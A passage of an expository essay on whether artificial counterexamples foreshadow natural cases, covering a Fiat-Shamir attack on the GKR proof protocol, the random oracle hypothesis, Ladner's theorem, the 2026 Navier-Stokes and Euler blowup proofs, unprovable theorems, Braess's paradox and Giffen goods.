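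The attack uses a circuit that always outputs some number γ followed by γ − 1. The prover claims that the output is (0, 0), which is impossible because the two numbers always differ. The true line is γ − X and the claimed line is zero everywhere, so they meet at X = γ. The cheat therefore works if γ equals the challenge, which after the Fiat-Shamir transform is

r = h(digest of the circuit, claimed output, commitment to the secret input)

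The prover can't arrange this by building r into the circuit, because that would change the circuit's digest and therefore r. Khovratovich and colleagues instead supply the digest as the secret input. The circuit computes the commitment to that input and puts everything through the hash, so γ comes out equal to r. If the hash gives 37, for example, the circuit outputs 37 and 36, and the true line passes through zero at 37, the point the verifier checks. Everything the prover has to show after that is true, so it can follow the protocol honestly.

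This works for every hash function, but Theorem 1 in the paper has a condition. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest chain of gates, and the protocol handles circuits up to some maximum depth d. The attack needs

d = d_hash + d_commitment + a small constant

so that the circuit has room to compute both the hash and the commitment. This is easy to satisfy in practice. As Arnon and Yogev point out, engineers want hash functions to be simple and fast, and they build proof systems to check large computations.

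A false claim about a circuit that outputs γ and γ − 1 is not worth much to a thief. Theorem 2 is more worrying. It starts from any circuit of the permitted depth and any output that the attacker would like to "prove", and produces a second circuit that computes exactly the same function as the first but for which the false proof works. The new circuit ends by computing

(a − b)(c − d) + d

where c is the correct answer and d now stands for the attacker's. The circuit sets a = γ and b = γ − 1, so the result is always c. In the false proof, the prover pretends that a and b are both 0, which makes the result d. The lie is again that (γ, γ − 1) is (0, 0), and it disappears at the challenge that the circuit has predicted.

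Someone could rewrite a homework-marking program in this way so that it still gave every student the right mark, but its author could prove that a set of wrong answers had earned full marks. Testing helps even less here than against the undefendable circuits of the backdoor game, because those circuits do give a wrong output on the trigger. Any guarantee must therefore depend on how the program is written as well as what it computes.

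The original program may still be safe, because the attack requires people to accept the rewritten one. There is no known attack on circuits that are too simple to compute the hash, but nobody has proved them safe. Searching a circuit for a copy of the hash doesn't establish that it is safe, because some circuits run whatever program they receive as input, and an attacker can put the code for the hash in the secret input. Khovratovich and colleagues describe such a circuit whose design doesn't refer to any particular hash, although it is too deep to be very practical.

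### Repairing the transform

The company Polyhedra used a version of the protocol in its proof system, Expander. Before publishing in January 2025, Khovratovich and colleagues warned Polyhedra and suggested a change to the transform, which it quickly adopted. The change is meant to make the hash more complex than any circuit the system accepts, so that none of those circuits can compute it.

Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical as a general remedy, because the verifier has to compute the hash too, and these systems are meant to spare the verifier a long computation. They instead add a puzzle that takes more steps to solve than the circuit contains but is quick to check. The prover solves it and includes the solution in the hash's input. The attacking circuit can no longer predict the challenge, because it is too small to solve the puzzle. A lucky guess occasionally solves a Bitcoin-style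 puzzle immediately, so they designed a puzzle that guessing almost never solves.

They also explain why the proof in the random oracle model does not cover the attack. In that proof, the random box is chosen after the designer has fixed the protocol, and the circuit has no access to it. Arnon and Yogev changed only this assumption, letting the circuit query the box. The ordinary Fiat-Shamir transform then fails even though the box is perfectly random. The damaging assumption was therefore that the computation being checked does not involve the hash, rather than that the hash looks random.

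They proved their version of the transform secure in this new model for three-message protocols. GKR doesn't fit the model, so the result is only evidence that the new transform is secure for it. They also acknowledge that some contrived protocols, including the one from 2019, still defeat the new transform.

### How contrived is the attack?

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier praised the theory but expected no practical attacks. He wrote that the result extends a known problem to "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived) situations", and that extending it to natural ones would be a completely different matter. He agreed that the result rules out any general proof that the Fiat-Shamir transform is secure.

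Khovratovich and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. Blockchain developers often use recursive proofs, which show that someone has correctly checked earlier proofs, because this can compress many proofs into one. Checking a Fiat-Shamir proof involves computing the hash, so the circuits for recursive proofs contain the hash for reasons unrelated to an attack. Real systems therefore accept circuits of the kind the theorem needs. The attacking circuit itself is still contrived, since nobody would write one that takes its own digest and outputs γ and γ − 1 except to attack the system.

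Whether that matters depends on who chooses the circuit. Justin Thaler, a cryptographer at Georgetown University, told Quanta Magazine that real applications were unlikely to use programs containing the malicious one, because others would probably be more efficient. In the near term, he was more concerned about ordinary bugs. Canetti pointed out that programmers often adapt code for different operating systems and that complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might slip in a malicious version. Yogev believed that someone could use the attack to steal money.

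Later work gives both sides some support. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extends the attack to systems that accept a program and automatically convert it into the equations they check. If the conversion is flexible enough, whoever writes the program can prove false statements. Variants of two other published proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. Fenzi notes that in modern systems a potential attacker often supplies the program, which greatly weakens the objection that no sensible person would write it. One remedy is to compute the first challenge from the finished equations instead of the program. Fenzi proved that the system is then as sound as the underlying protocol is when the equations are supplied directly.

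The flaws found in working software have been simpler, which so far seems to support Thaler's priorities. *Unfaithful Claims*, published by the security firm OtterSec in March 2026, reports that six proof systems, including Expander, had not always included the whole public claim in the hash before generating challenges. A cheating prover could therefore adjust the claim after learning the challenge, without needing a self-referential circuit. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, describes a related omission that auditors found in 2023 in a verifier that was not yet in use.

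The theoretical attack has nonetheless changed what careful researchers claim. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a partly computer-checked security proof for a deployed GKR protocol. The proof covers only the interactive version, and the paper cites the 2025 attack as a reason not to make claims about the version with a hash.

### The random oracle hypothesis

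Complexity theorists once made a different inference from random functions, and it failed. The central question in their field is whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Theorists also ask this question about computers with access to an oracle, a box that answers certain questions in a single step.

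In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle for which P equals NP and another for which it doesn't. Most of the proof methods known at the time work equally well whatever the oracle, so none of them could settle whether P equals NP. A construction that rules out a whole class of proof methods in this way is called a barrier result. As with any refutation, it doesn't matter that the oracles are highly artificial.

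In 1981, Charles Bennett and John Gill studied a typical oracle, one whose answers are coin tosses, and proved that P differs from NP relative to it with probability 1. They also proposed what became known as the random oracle hypothesis, that a relationship between complexity classes that holds for almost every oracle also holds without one.

The most convincing counterexample involves interactive proofs. IP is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer. In 1990 Adi Shamir completed a proof that IP equals PSPACE, the large class that appears in the theorem about debate. Richard Chang and six co-authors then proved that the two classes differ for almost every oracle. Other counterexamples were already known, but IP and PSPACE were classes that people studied for their own sake.

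A simple example shows why an oracle makes such a difference. Suppose the oracle gives n random bits for each of the 2ⁿ strings of length n, and the prover claims that no string gets all ones. For large n, this is true about 37% of the time. The verifier has time to look up only a tiny fraction of the strings. If someone changed the oracle's answer to all ones on a string that the verifier almost never looks up, the claim would become false, but the prover could repeat the same conversation and almost always convince the verifier.

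A real computation has structure that the verifier can use. Shamir's proof turns logical statements into polynomials, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The verifier can then put in numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking a random point will almost certainly expose a false claim. GKR uses the same idea when it draws a line through two outputs. A random oracle's answers have no short formula to turn into a polynomial.

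Both failures occur because a real function, unlike a random one, has a short description. That description lets an honest verifier check more than the random oracle hypothesis would allow, and it lets a cheating prover build the Fiat-Shamir hash into a circuit. Bennett and Gill had evidence about nearly all oracles, not just one contrived example, but it didn't carry over to ordinary computers because they aren't typical draws from the set of computers with random oracles. Similarly, a trained network isn't a typical draw from networks with random parameters.

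### Ladner's theorem

Other artificial constructions have neither generalised to natural cases nor misled anyone. The hardest problems in NP are the NP-complete ones, to which every other problem in NP can be efficiently converted. In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that if P differs from NP, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete.

Ladner's method can start from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The method builds a new problem that matches satisfiability for formulas in some ranges of length and has the answer "no" for all formulas in the ranges between. Each matching range continues until the next fast algorithm on a list gives a wrong answer to the new problem. Each "no" range continues until the next method of converting satisfiability into the new problem fails. If any range went on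 forever, satisfiability would have a fast algorithm, contradicting the assumption that P differs from NP. Every fast algorithm and every conversion therefore fails eventually, so the new problem is intermediate.

This problem is of interest only for the proof it was built for. Factoring large numbers and deciding whether two networks have the same structure are natural candidates for intermediate problems, which are in NP but are neither in P nor NP-complete. But no one has proved that either is intermediate, even assuming that P differs from NP. In 2015 László Babai found an algorithm for the network problem that is only moderately slower than polynomial time, so that problem may turn out to be easy.

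One large natural family of problems contains no intermediate ones. In a constraint satisfaction problem, each variable must be given a value from a fixed finite set, subject to rules drawn from a fixed finite set of kinds. An example is colouring a network so that no two linked points match, which is in P with two colours and NP-complete with three. In 2017 Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved that every problem of this type is either in P or NP-complete. Ladner's theorem still holds, but it does not show that intermediate problems are common in natural families.

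## Fluid equations and other cases from mathematics

In the fifty years since Ladner constructed his artificial problem, nobody has proved that any natural problem shares its property. Progress on fluids was faster. In 2014 a mathematician proved that a specially altered version of the equations of fluid flow can break down by concentrating energy into an ever smaller region, and by November 2026 others had proved that the real equations can break down too. The later work did not adapt the 2014 construction, so the mechanism apparently did not carry over to the real equations.

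### Can a smooth flow blow up?

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, and the left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as the flow carries it along. On the right, νΔu is friction within the fluid (ν is its viscosity), −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The condition ∇ · u = 0 means each parcel keeps its volume. The Euler equations are the same equations without friction (ν = 0).

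A flow blows up if its speed, or how sharply its velocity changes from place to place, becomes infinite in a finite time. The term that could cause this is (u · ∇)u, which in effect multiplies the velocity by itself. A quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own square, dy/dt = y², goes from 1 to infinity in one unit of time, because the solution is y = 1/(1 − t). Friction evens out differences in velocity, but it may not always do so fast enough to prevent blow-up.

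In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer in three dimensions. A proof could win by showing either that every smooth flow (one that can be differentiated any number of times) stays smooth forever when no outside force acts on it, or that some smooth initial flow and smooth force together lead to a breakdown. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that the answer has no immediate practical consequences, because real water consists of molecules.

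Without an outside force, friction steadily reduces the fluid's kinetic energy, but the remaining energy could concentrate in a smaller and smaller region. Suppose all the energy of a blob of fluid moves into a blob half as wide. The new blob has an eighth of the volume, so its speed is √8, or about 2.8, times higher, and the fluid crosses it in about 1/5.7 of the time. Friction also acts faster at the smaller width, but only by a factor of 4. After ten halvings, the motion has sped up 32 times more than the friction. If each halving takes about as long as the fluid takes to cross the blob, infinitely many halvings fit into about 1.2 times the duration of the first. The loss of energy therefore doesn't rule out blowup by itself, though this calculation doesn't show that any flow would concentrate its energy this way.

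### An equation altered to blow up

People who tried to prove that flows stay smooth often combined the energy law with upper bounds on the size of the nonlinear term. Experts had long suspected, from calculations like the one above, that these two facts were not enough, but they had no proof, and new attempts kept appearing. Terence Tao (2014) proved that they are not enough in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*.

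With ν = 1 and no outside force, one can write the equation as

∂u/∂t = Δu + B(u, u)

where B(u, u) combines the nonlinear term and the pressure. This part of the equation moves energy around without creating or destroying any. Tao replaced B with a weighted average of many altered copies, in which the flows have been rotated, rescaled and filtered by wavelength. Averaging can't make the upper bounds much worse, so the averaged version satisfies essentially all the bounds that B does. Tao chose the weights so that it conserves energy too, and then proved that some smooth initial flow blows up.

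A proof that true Navier-Stokes flows always stay smooth cannot be correct if it uses only the energy law and those upper bounds. Every step would also hold for the averaged equation, so the proof would imply that the averaged equation never blows up, which is false. This is a barrier result, like the oracle results that ruled out whole families of proofs about P and NP. It does not need to generalise, because it would hold even if the averaged equation were nothing like a fluid and even if real flows never blew up. Tao called the construction "rather artificial", since the weights keep only the interactions that drive the blowup and suppress those that might disrupt it.

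The barrier doesn't rule out proofs that use finer details of the equation. In 2003, for example, Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimír Šverák proved that a flow stays smooth as long as a certain measure of its size stays bounded. Their argument depends on a feature of the true equation that the averaged equation generally lacks.

Earlier researchers had altered the equation in other ways. Some versions blew up but violated the energy law, so perhaps that law prevented blow-up in real fluids. Three other models obeyed the law and seemed to blow up only in five or more dimensions. Mathematicians proved that all three stay smooth in three dimensions. Anyone who had treated these models as independent evidence would have concluded that real three-dimensional flows stay smooth too, and we now know that this is wrong.

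One of the three, by Nets Katz and Nataša Pavlović, uses a single number to represent the energy at each scale, and energy flows from each scale to the next smaller one. Some of the energy moves on before the rest arrives, so it spreads thinly over many scales and friction absorbs it. Tao used four numbers for each scale and connected them like the components of an electronic circuit, so that energy stays at one scale and then moves almost all at once to the next. The solution behaves like a machine that builds a slightly smaller and faster copy of itself and then shuts down, and small disturbances do not stop it from working.

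Tao proposed trying to build such a machine from frictionless fluid. One would design logic gates out of the fluid, make them tolerate small errors, and program the fluid to copy itself at ever smaller scales. People have built self-copying patterns in Conway's Game of Life, which also follows simple fixed rules. The true Euler equations conserve other quantities besides energy, which restricts the possible gates. In a blog post about the paper, Tao wrote that he was increasingly inclined to believe that the true equation blows up, though only for a very small set of initial flows. In 2021 Robert Cardona and three co-authors constructed a steady Euler flow that can simulate any computer. The flow is in a curved space whose geometry they chose for the purpose, and it doesn't blow up.

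### Blowup with an outside force

Another approach keeps the true equations but adds an outside force f. Blowup is easy to produce if f can be anything. One can take any flow that blows up, compute how far it is from satisfying the unforced equations, and set f equal to the difference. Usually f becomes infinite too, so the blowup is unsurprising. It is hard to find a flow that blows up while f stays smooth.

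Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way of doing this in a 2021 doctoral thesis and in later work with his supervisor, Diego Córdoba. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains their strategy for a general equation N(u) = f. One starts with a flow u_lo that varies gently and needs a force f_lo. One then adds a ripple u_hi with a much shorter wavelength, at the cost of a small extra force f_hi:

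N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi

The ripple starts tiny, and the existing flow amplifies it. Because the ripple almost satisfies the equation without f_hi, f_hi can be very small. Once the ripple has grown, it becomes part of the background that amplifies the next ripple, which has an even shorter wavelength.

A ripple of height a and frequency k has a slope of about ak. Suppose the first ripple has height 1/10 and frequency 100, the second has height 1/100 and frequency 10,000, and so on. The heights add up to 1/9, but the slopes (10, 100, 1,000, ...) grow without limit. The velocity can therefore stay bounded while its gradient blows up.

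The force has to shrink much faster, because each derivative multiplies its size by k. If a ripple of frequency k needs a force of size k^(−3/2), the first derivative has size k^(−1/2), which shrinks from one ripple to the next, but the second has size k^(1/2), which grows. *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations* (Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, 2023) achieved roughly this, with a force that can be differentiated once but not twice. For the force to be smooth, the exponent has to grow from one ripple to the next. If the force for the jth ripple has size k^(−j), its mth derivative has size k^(m−j), which shrinks rapidly once j is larger than m.

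Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa managed this for a simpler equation for fluid seeping through a porous material. They cancelled more and more of the remaining error as the ripples became shorter. Their force was smooth in space. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu later made it smooth in time as well, in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM blow-up to uniformly space-time smooth forcing*.

On 7 September 2026 Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked extensively with AI models, announced blowup with a smooth force for the porous-medium equation, the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations (which describe fluid whose density varies with temperature) and the three-dimensional Euler equations. The physics is easiest to follow in their paper *Blowup for the Boussinesq equations with smooth forcing*.

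Cold, heavy fluid lies above warm, light fluid. If some warm fluid moves up a little, it is lighter than its surroundings and rises faster. A temperature ripple can therefore grow in proportion to e^(√A·t), where A is the steepness of the temperature gradient. The ripple has a short wavelength, so its own gradient becomes very steep even though the temperature changes little. If the new gradient is 100 times steeper, the next ripple can grow ten times faster, which helps infinitely many stages fit into a finite time.

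Each ripple also sets the fluid spinning, which would interfere with the next one. Alpöge and Buckmaster rotate the ripple until its contribution to the spin is zero, keep it there while the next ripple grows, and then repeat. Tao's machine had a similar problem, with one stage interrupting another, but Tao solved it differently. Alpöge and Buckmaster give Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa "the primary intellectual credit for the underlying strategy".

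About twelve hours later, amid a dispute over credit, OpenAI announced a proof that the true Navier-Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. It settled the Millennium problem, whose statement allows such a force.

OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex. In the vortex's core, fluid spirals inwards and leaves along the axis. When time τ remains before the blowup, the core's radius is proportional to √τ and the fluid's speed there to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. With h = 0.005, as τ falls from 1 to one millionth, the radius shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the speed rises by a factor of about 1,070. The core's energy still falls about 810-fold, because its volume shrinks so quickly.

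The core almost satisfies the equations by itself, but joining it to the calmer fluid outside would require a force that becomes infinite. The proof therefore adds ripples in a ring around the core. Each starts with an exponentially small push, grows by drawing energy from the surrounding flow, and later fades through friction. The ripples carry just enough momentum inward or outward to replace the infinite part of the force.

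Quanta Magazine reports that both groups relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. Both proofs use short ripples that the existing flow amplifies. In the layered method, the ripples produce the blowup, whereas in OpenAI's proof the blowup happens in the core and the ripples keep the force smooth. The idea of amplified ripples seems to have carried over to Navier-Stokes, but the complete mechanism did not.

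### Removing the force

In the layered method, the force starts each ripple at the right moment and absorbs the small errors that remain. The same week, OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation* showed how to do without the force. All the ripples are present in the initial flow, but so small that the flow is smooth. If a ripple has a frequency of one million, taking ten derivatives multiplies its size by 10⁶⁰. If that ripple will later grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, it can start at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of its final height, so its tenth derivative is initially only about 10⁻⁴⁰ of that height.

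The proof adds one ripple at a time, along with corrections that cancel the remaining errors, so each stage gives an exact solution with no force. The initial flows of these solutions converge to a smooth limit, while their largest velocity gradients grow without bound by a certain time. The flow that starts from the limit cannot stay smooth past that time, because it would then stay close to the others and share their unbounded gradients, which is a contradiction. OpenAI notes that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's forced Euler construction also uses one layer to amplify a more localised one.

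Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that two more proofs without a force followed on 20 November. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu produced a readable proof for the Euler equations, and Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup for Navier-Stokes. Both teams used AI heavily, and both proofs have computer-checked versions.

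The Navier-Stokes proof starts from a flow that a computer found numerically. This flow is nearly self-similar, meaning almost the same pattern keeps returning, smaller and faster each time. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Similarly, a computer can prove that 2 has a square root between 1.4142 and 1.4143 by checking that 1.4142² is less than 2 and 1.4143² is greater. For a fluid, the proof must also show that small errors in the computed flow don't grow out of control. In a July talk, whose abstract theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted, Buckmaster described how computers can attach guaranteed error bounds to such calculations.

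Most specialists had expected the numerical route to work, in which a simulation finds an apparent blowup and a proof then shows that it is real. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated an apparent blowup of the Euler equations in a cylinder, and Hou and Jiajie Chen later proved that it was real. In a post on 8 September, Tao (2026) called this route more "mainstream" than the forced one and described a new candidate blowup for the Euler equations that a neural network had found. He warned that a rigorous proof of its stability might still take enormous effort.

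| Result | Equation | Outside force | What produces the blowup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao, 2014 | Averaged Navier-Stokes | None | Circuits that copy themselves at smaller scales |
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, 2023 | Euler | Rough | Ripples that amplify shorter ripples |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster, September 2026 | Boussinesq | Smooth | Ripples that amplify shorter ripples |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Navier-Stokes | Smooth | A shrinking vortex |
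| OpenAI, September 2026 | Euler | None | Ripples that amplify shorter ripples |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster, November 2026 | Navier-Stokes | None | A nearly self-similar flow, found numerically |

Tao's artificial equation was therefore a correct guide to the real one, but none of the proofs described here builds logic gates out of fluid. The averaging had removed the interactions most likely to disrupt the machine, and a real fluid has all of them. Before 2026, the averaged blowup was at best weak evidence about real flows, because other altered equations did not blow up. The barrier was valid throughout and gave people reason to avoid a class of proofs that could not work.

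The layered method carried over from forced to unforced Euler flows, probably because the force contributed so little. The existing flow supplied nearly all of each ripple's growth, so OpenAI could replace the force with tiny features of the initial flow and some corrections. The attack on the Fiat-Shamir transform became more realistic in a similar way, once cryptographers found that a standard protocol could replace the purpose-built one.

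Friction may explain why the unforced Navier-Stokes proof took a different approach. With ν = 1, friction shrinks a ripple of frequency k by a factor of e^(k²t) in time t. For k = 1,000 and t = 0.01, that factor is more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. A ripple placed in the initial flow would usually vanish long before it was needed, whereas a force can start it later. For Navier-Stokes, the forced result correctly predicted the unforced one, but the layered mechanism doesn't seem to have carried over.

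All these theorems are existence results. Tao pointed out in 2014 that a solution could blow up from one carefully designed initial flow while solutions from most initial flows stay smooth, and the 2026 proofs do not rule this out.

### Gödel's sentence and its natural successors

In logic, more than forty years passed between a famous artificial example of a true statement that Peano arithmetic can't prove and the first natural ones. Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to encode statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be about what the axioms prove. He used this to build a sentence G that is true exactly when Peano arithmetic does not prove it. If the axioms proved G, then G would be false. So if they prove only true statements, they can't prove G, and G is therefore true. If G is added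 to the axioms, the same method produces a new sentence that the longer list can't prove.

This refuted David Hilbert's hope for a set of axioms that would settle every mathematical question. But number theorists had no reason to care about G, and could reasonably doubt that they would ever ask a question about whole numbers that these axioms couldn't settle.

In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a more ordinary example. Any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Ramsey's theorem generalises this. However one colours the pairs (or triples, or larger groups) in a big enough set, there is a subset of the desired size whose groups are all the same colour. Paris and Harrington used sets of whole numbers and also required the subset to have at least as many members as its smallest number. For example, {3, 7, 20} qualifies but {5, 7, 20} doesn't.

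A short argument using infinite sets proves this stronger theorem, but Peano arithmetic can't. Paris and Harrington showed that the theorem implies that Peano arithmetic's axioms never lead to a contradiction, which Gödel had already shown Peano arithmetic can't prove. Gödel's conclusion and the mechanism behind it therefore both apply to this theorem. The extra condition is still contrived in the sense that Paris and Harrington were looking for something unprovable.

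Goodstein sequences are a better natural instance. To start from 4, write it as 2², change every 2 to a 3, and subtract 1, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Then write 26 as 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, change the base from 3 to 4, and subtract 1 again, which gives 41. The next terms are 60 and 83. The sequence keeps growing for a very long time but eventually falls to zero, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that this happens from every starting number. The proof replaces each base with an infinite number and shows that the resulting values always decrease, which they can't do for ever. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can't prove Goodstein's theorem. Goodstein was a logician interested in such limits on what can be proved, but the theorem is about arithmetic, not proofs.

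In the early 1980s Harvey Friedman found a statement about finite trees whose proof requires much stronger axioms than these. It is a finite form of a theorem by Joseph Kruskal that computer scientists use to prove that certain programs always stop.

ZFC, the set of axioms that most mathematicians work with, can prove all of these theorems. There are natural questions that ZFC can't settle. By 1963, Gödel and Paul Cohen had together shown this for the best known one, which is whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Most such questions are about infinite sets, and the known examples about whole numbers still look designed. In 2023, for instance, Johannes Riebel described a simple computer with 745 internal states that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the computer runs for ever, but ZFC can't prove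 that it does.

Friedman has spent decades looking for more natural examples, and mathematicians disagree about how natural his examples are. He has also conjectured that a weak fragment of Peano arithmetic can prove every theorem about finite objects in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. People sometimes wondered whether famous unsolved problems might be unprovable, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has many consequences for prime numbers. In the post about the unforced fluid proofs, Tao reports that Alpöge used an AI model to produce a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis, so it isn't an example of an unprovable statement.

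Natural examples are much more common if one asks what algorithms can decide instead of what axioms can prove. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He did this by describing a purpose-built program that does the opposite of whatever the algorithm predicts. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, answering a question Hilbert had asked in 1900. Turing's result carried over because such equations can simulate any computer, the ability Tao hoped to find in fluids. But the equations used in the simulation are long and peculiar, and number theorists rarely meet similar ones in their ordinary work.

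## Odd cases in economics and the search for real ones

Mathematicians follow up an artificial example by proving more theorems. Economists can also look for a real case or run an experiment, and they have done so for several results that once seemed like curiosities.

### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which building a new road makes every trip longer. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow and take T/100 minutes when T drivers use them. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

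Suppose the government now builds a road from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to go from Start through A and B to End needs only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others follow. Eventually all 4,000 take this route, each narrow road takes 40 minutes, and every trip takes 80. Nobody can do better by switching back, because either old route would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Every driver would save 15 minutes if they all agreed to ignore the new road, but each would then be tempted to use it.

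This refutes the claim that an extra road can't hurt drivers who each choose their quickest route. Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' paradox*, showed that in Braess's network the effect depends on how many people travel and how quickly the roads become congested. For the roads above, the times are:

| Drivers | Minutes without the new road | Minutes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
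| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 95 |

The new road does harm only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. With fewer, the narrow roads are fast enough for the shortcut to help, and with more, the narrow roads are so slow that nobody wants to use both. The harm is greatest with 4,500 drivers, when the new road lengthens each trip by a third, from 67.5 minutes to 90. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that a new road can't increase total travel time by more than a third in any network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic.

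Two theorems suggest that the paradox is common. In *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox* (1983), Richard Steinberg and Willard Zangwill found conditions under which a new route slows everyone down, and concluded that the paradox is "about as likely to occur as not occur". In 2010 Gregory Valiant and Roughgarden proved that it is likely in large random networks. *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network* (2012) cites both results as evidence that the paradox is widespread.

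But both are average-case results, so they depend on which cases are averaged. Steinberg and Zangwill's figure describes a new route picked at random, whereas planners build a road because they expect it to help. Valiant and Roughgarden proved that almost every large random network has at least one level of traffic at which closing some set of roads would speed up every trip by a fixed proportion. They did not prove that this happens at most levels of traffic. The effect arises for much the same reason as in Braess's example. A large random network has so many routes through the middle that crossing it takes almost no time, so the middle acts like the free road from A to B. Real streets mostly connect neighbouring junctions, and crossing a city takes a while.

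How often such effects occur also depends on how one measures performance. *The Kemeny-Braess Paradox in Random Graphs* (2026) considers someone wandering through a network at random, rather than drivers choosing routes. Dense random networks seem to contain many links that make performance worse by one standard measure, which is related to how quickly the wanderer's position stops depending on the starting point. If performance is instead measured by the average time to reach a random destination, these networks almost never contain such links once each point has more than about 3.26 ln n links, where n is the number of points (about 45 links each for a million points).

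The evidence from real cities is mostly anecdotal. New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and congestion in the area fell, but that day was a Sunday, when traffic may have been lighter anyway. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway. In Stuttgart, new roads built in the 1960s did not improve traffic until the city closed a section of one of them. None of these stories includes a comparison with similar streets where nothing changed.

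They also have a simpler explanation. All 4,000 of Braess's drivers make the trip whatever happens, but real people can travel at another time, take a train or stay at home. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, traffic on the other bridges increased, but fewer cars crossed the river in total. *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, from the transport consultancy Veitch Lister, argues that traffic disappears just as demand for anything falls when its price rises, and that the paradox belongs in textbooks. In 2008 Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong calculated which street closures in Boston, New York and London would speed up trips. Apparently no city has tested this by closing those streets and timing the same trips before and after.

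The mechanism can be built out of springs, which shows that the mathematics can describe a physical system, but not that it describes traffic in Manhattan. A weight hangs from two springs joined end to end by a short string, so each spring carries the full weight and stretches by 20 cm. Two longer strings each have 5 cm of slack. One runs from the ceiling to the top of the lower spring, and the other from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. Cutting the short string makes the springs share the weight, so each stretches by only 10 cm and the weight rises by 5 cm.

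### Goods that sell more when their price rises

People usually buy less of something when it becomes more expensive. In 1895 the economist Alfred Marshall described an exception, which he credited to Robert Giffen. When the price of bread rose, poor families could no longer afford much meat, so they ate more bread.

Suppose someone needs ten portions of food a day and has 28 yuan to spend. A portion of rice costs 1 yuan and a portion of meat costs 10. They like meat, so they buy eight portions of rice and two of meat. If the price of rice rises to 2 yuan, this diet would cost 36 yuan, so they switch to nine portions of rice and one of meat. They eat more rice because rice has become more expensive. But if rice reaches 3.50 yuan, their whole budget buys only eight portions of it, so they eat less rice than they did at 2 yuan. The effect therefore requires people who are poor but not too poor.

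In general, a 1% rise in price changes demand by e per cent, where

e = h − b × w

Here h is the change in demand if the person received enough money to make up for the higher price, and it is never positive. The share of the budget spent on the good is b, and w is the percentage change in demand when the person becomes 1% richer. For e to be positive, the person must spend much of their budget on the good and buy considerably less of it as they get richer. If h is −0.2, b is 0.5 and w is −1.2, then e is +0.4.

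For more than a century, nobody had a convincing real example of a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises. Textbooks used potatoes in the Irish famine, but potatoes were expensive because blight had destroyed much of the crop, so people as a whole can't have eaten more of them. In 1966 George Stigler wrote that any economist who found an exception to the law of demand would be sure of professional immortality, and he inferred that economists had been looking for one. Rats in a laboratory did show the effect when given a limited "budget" for root beer and a quinine drink.

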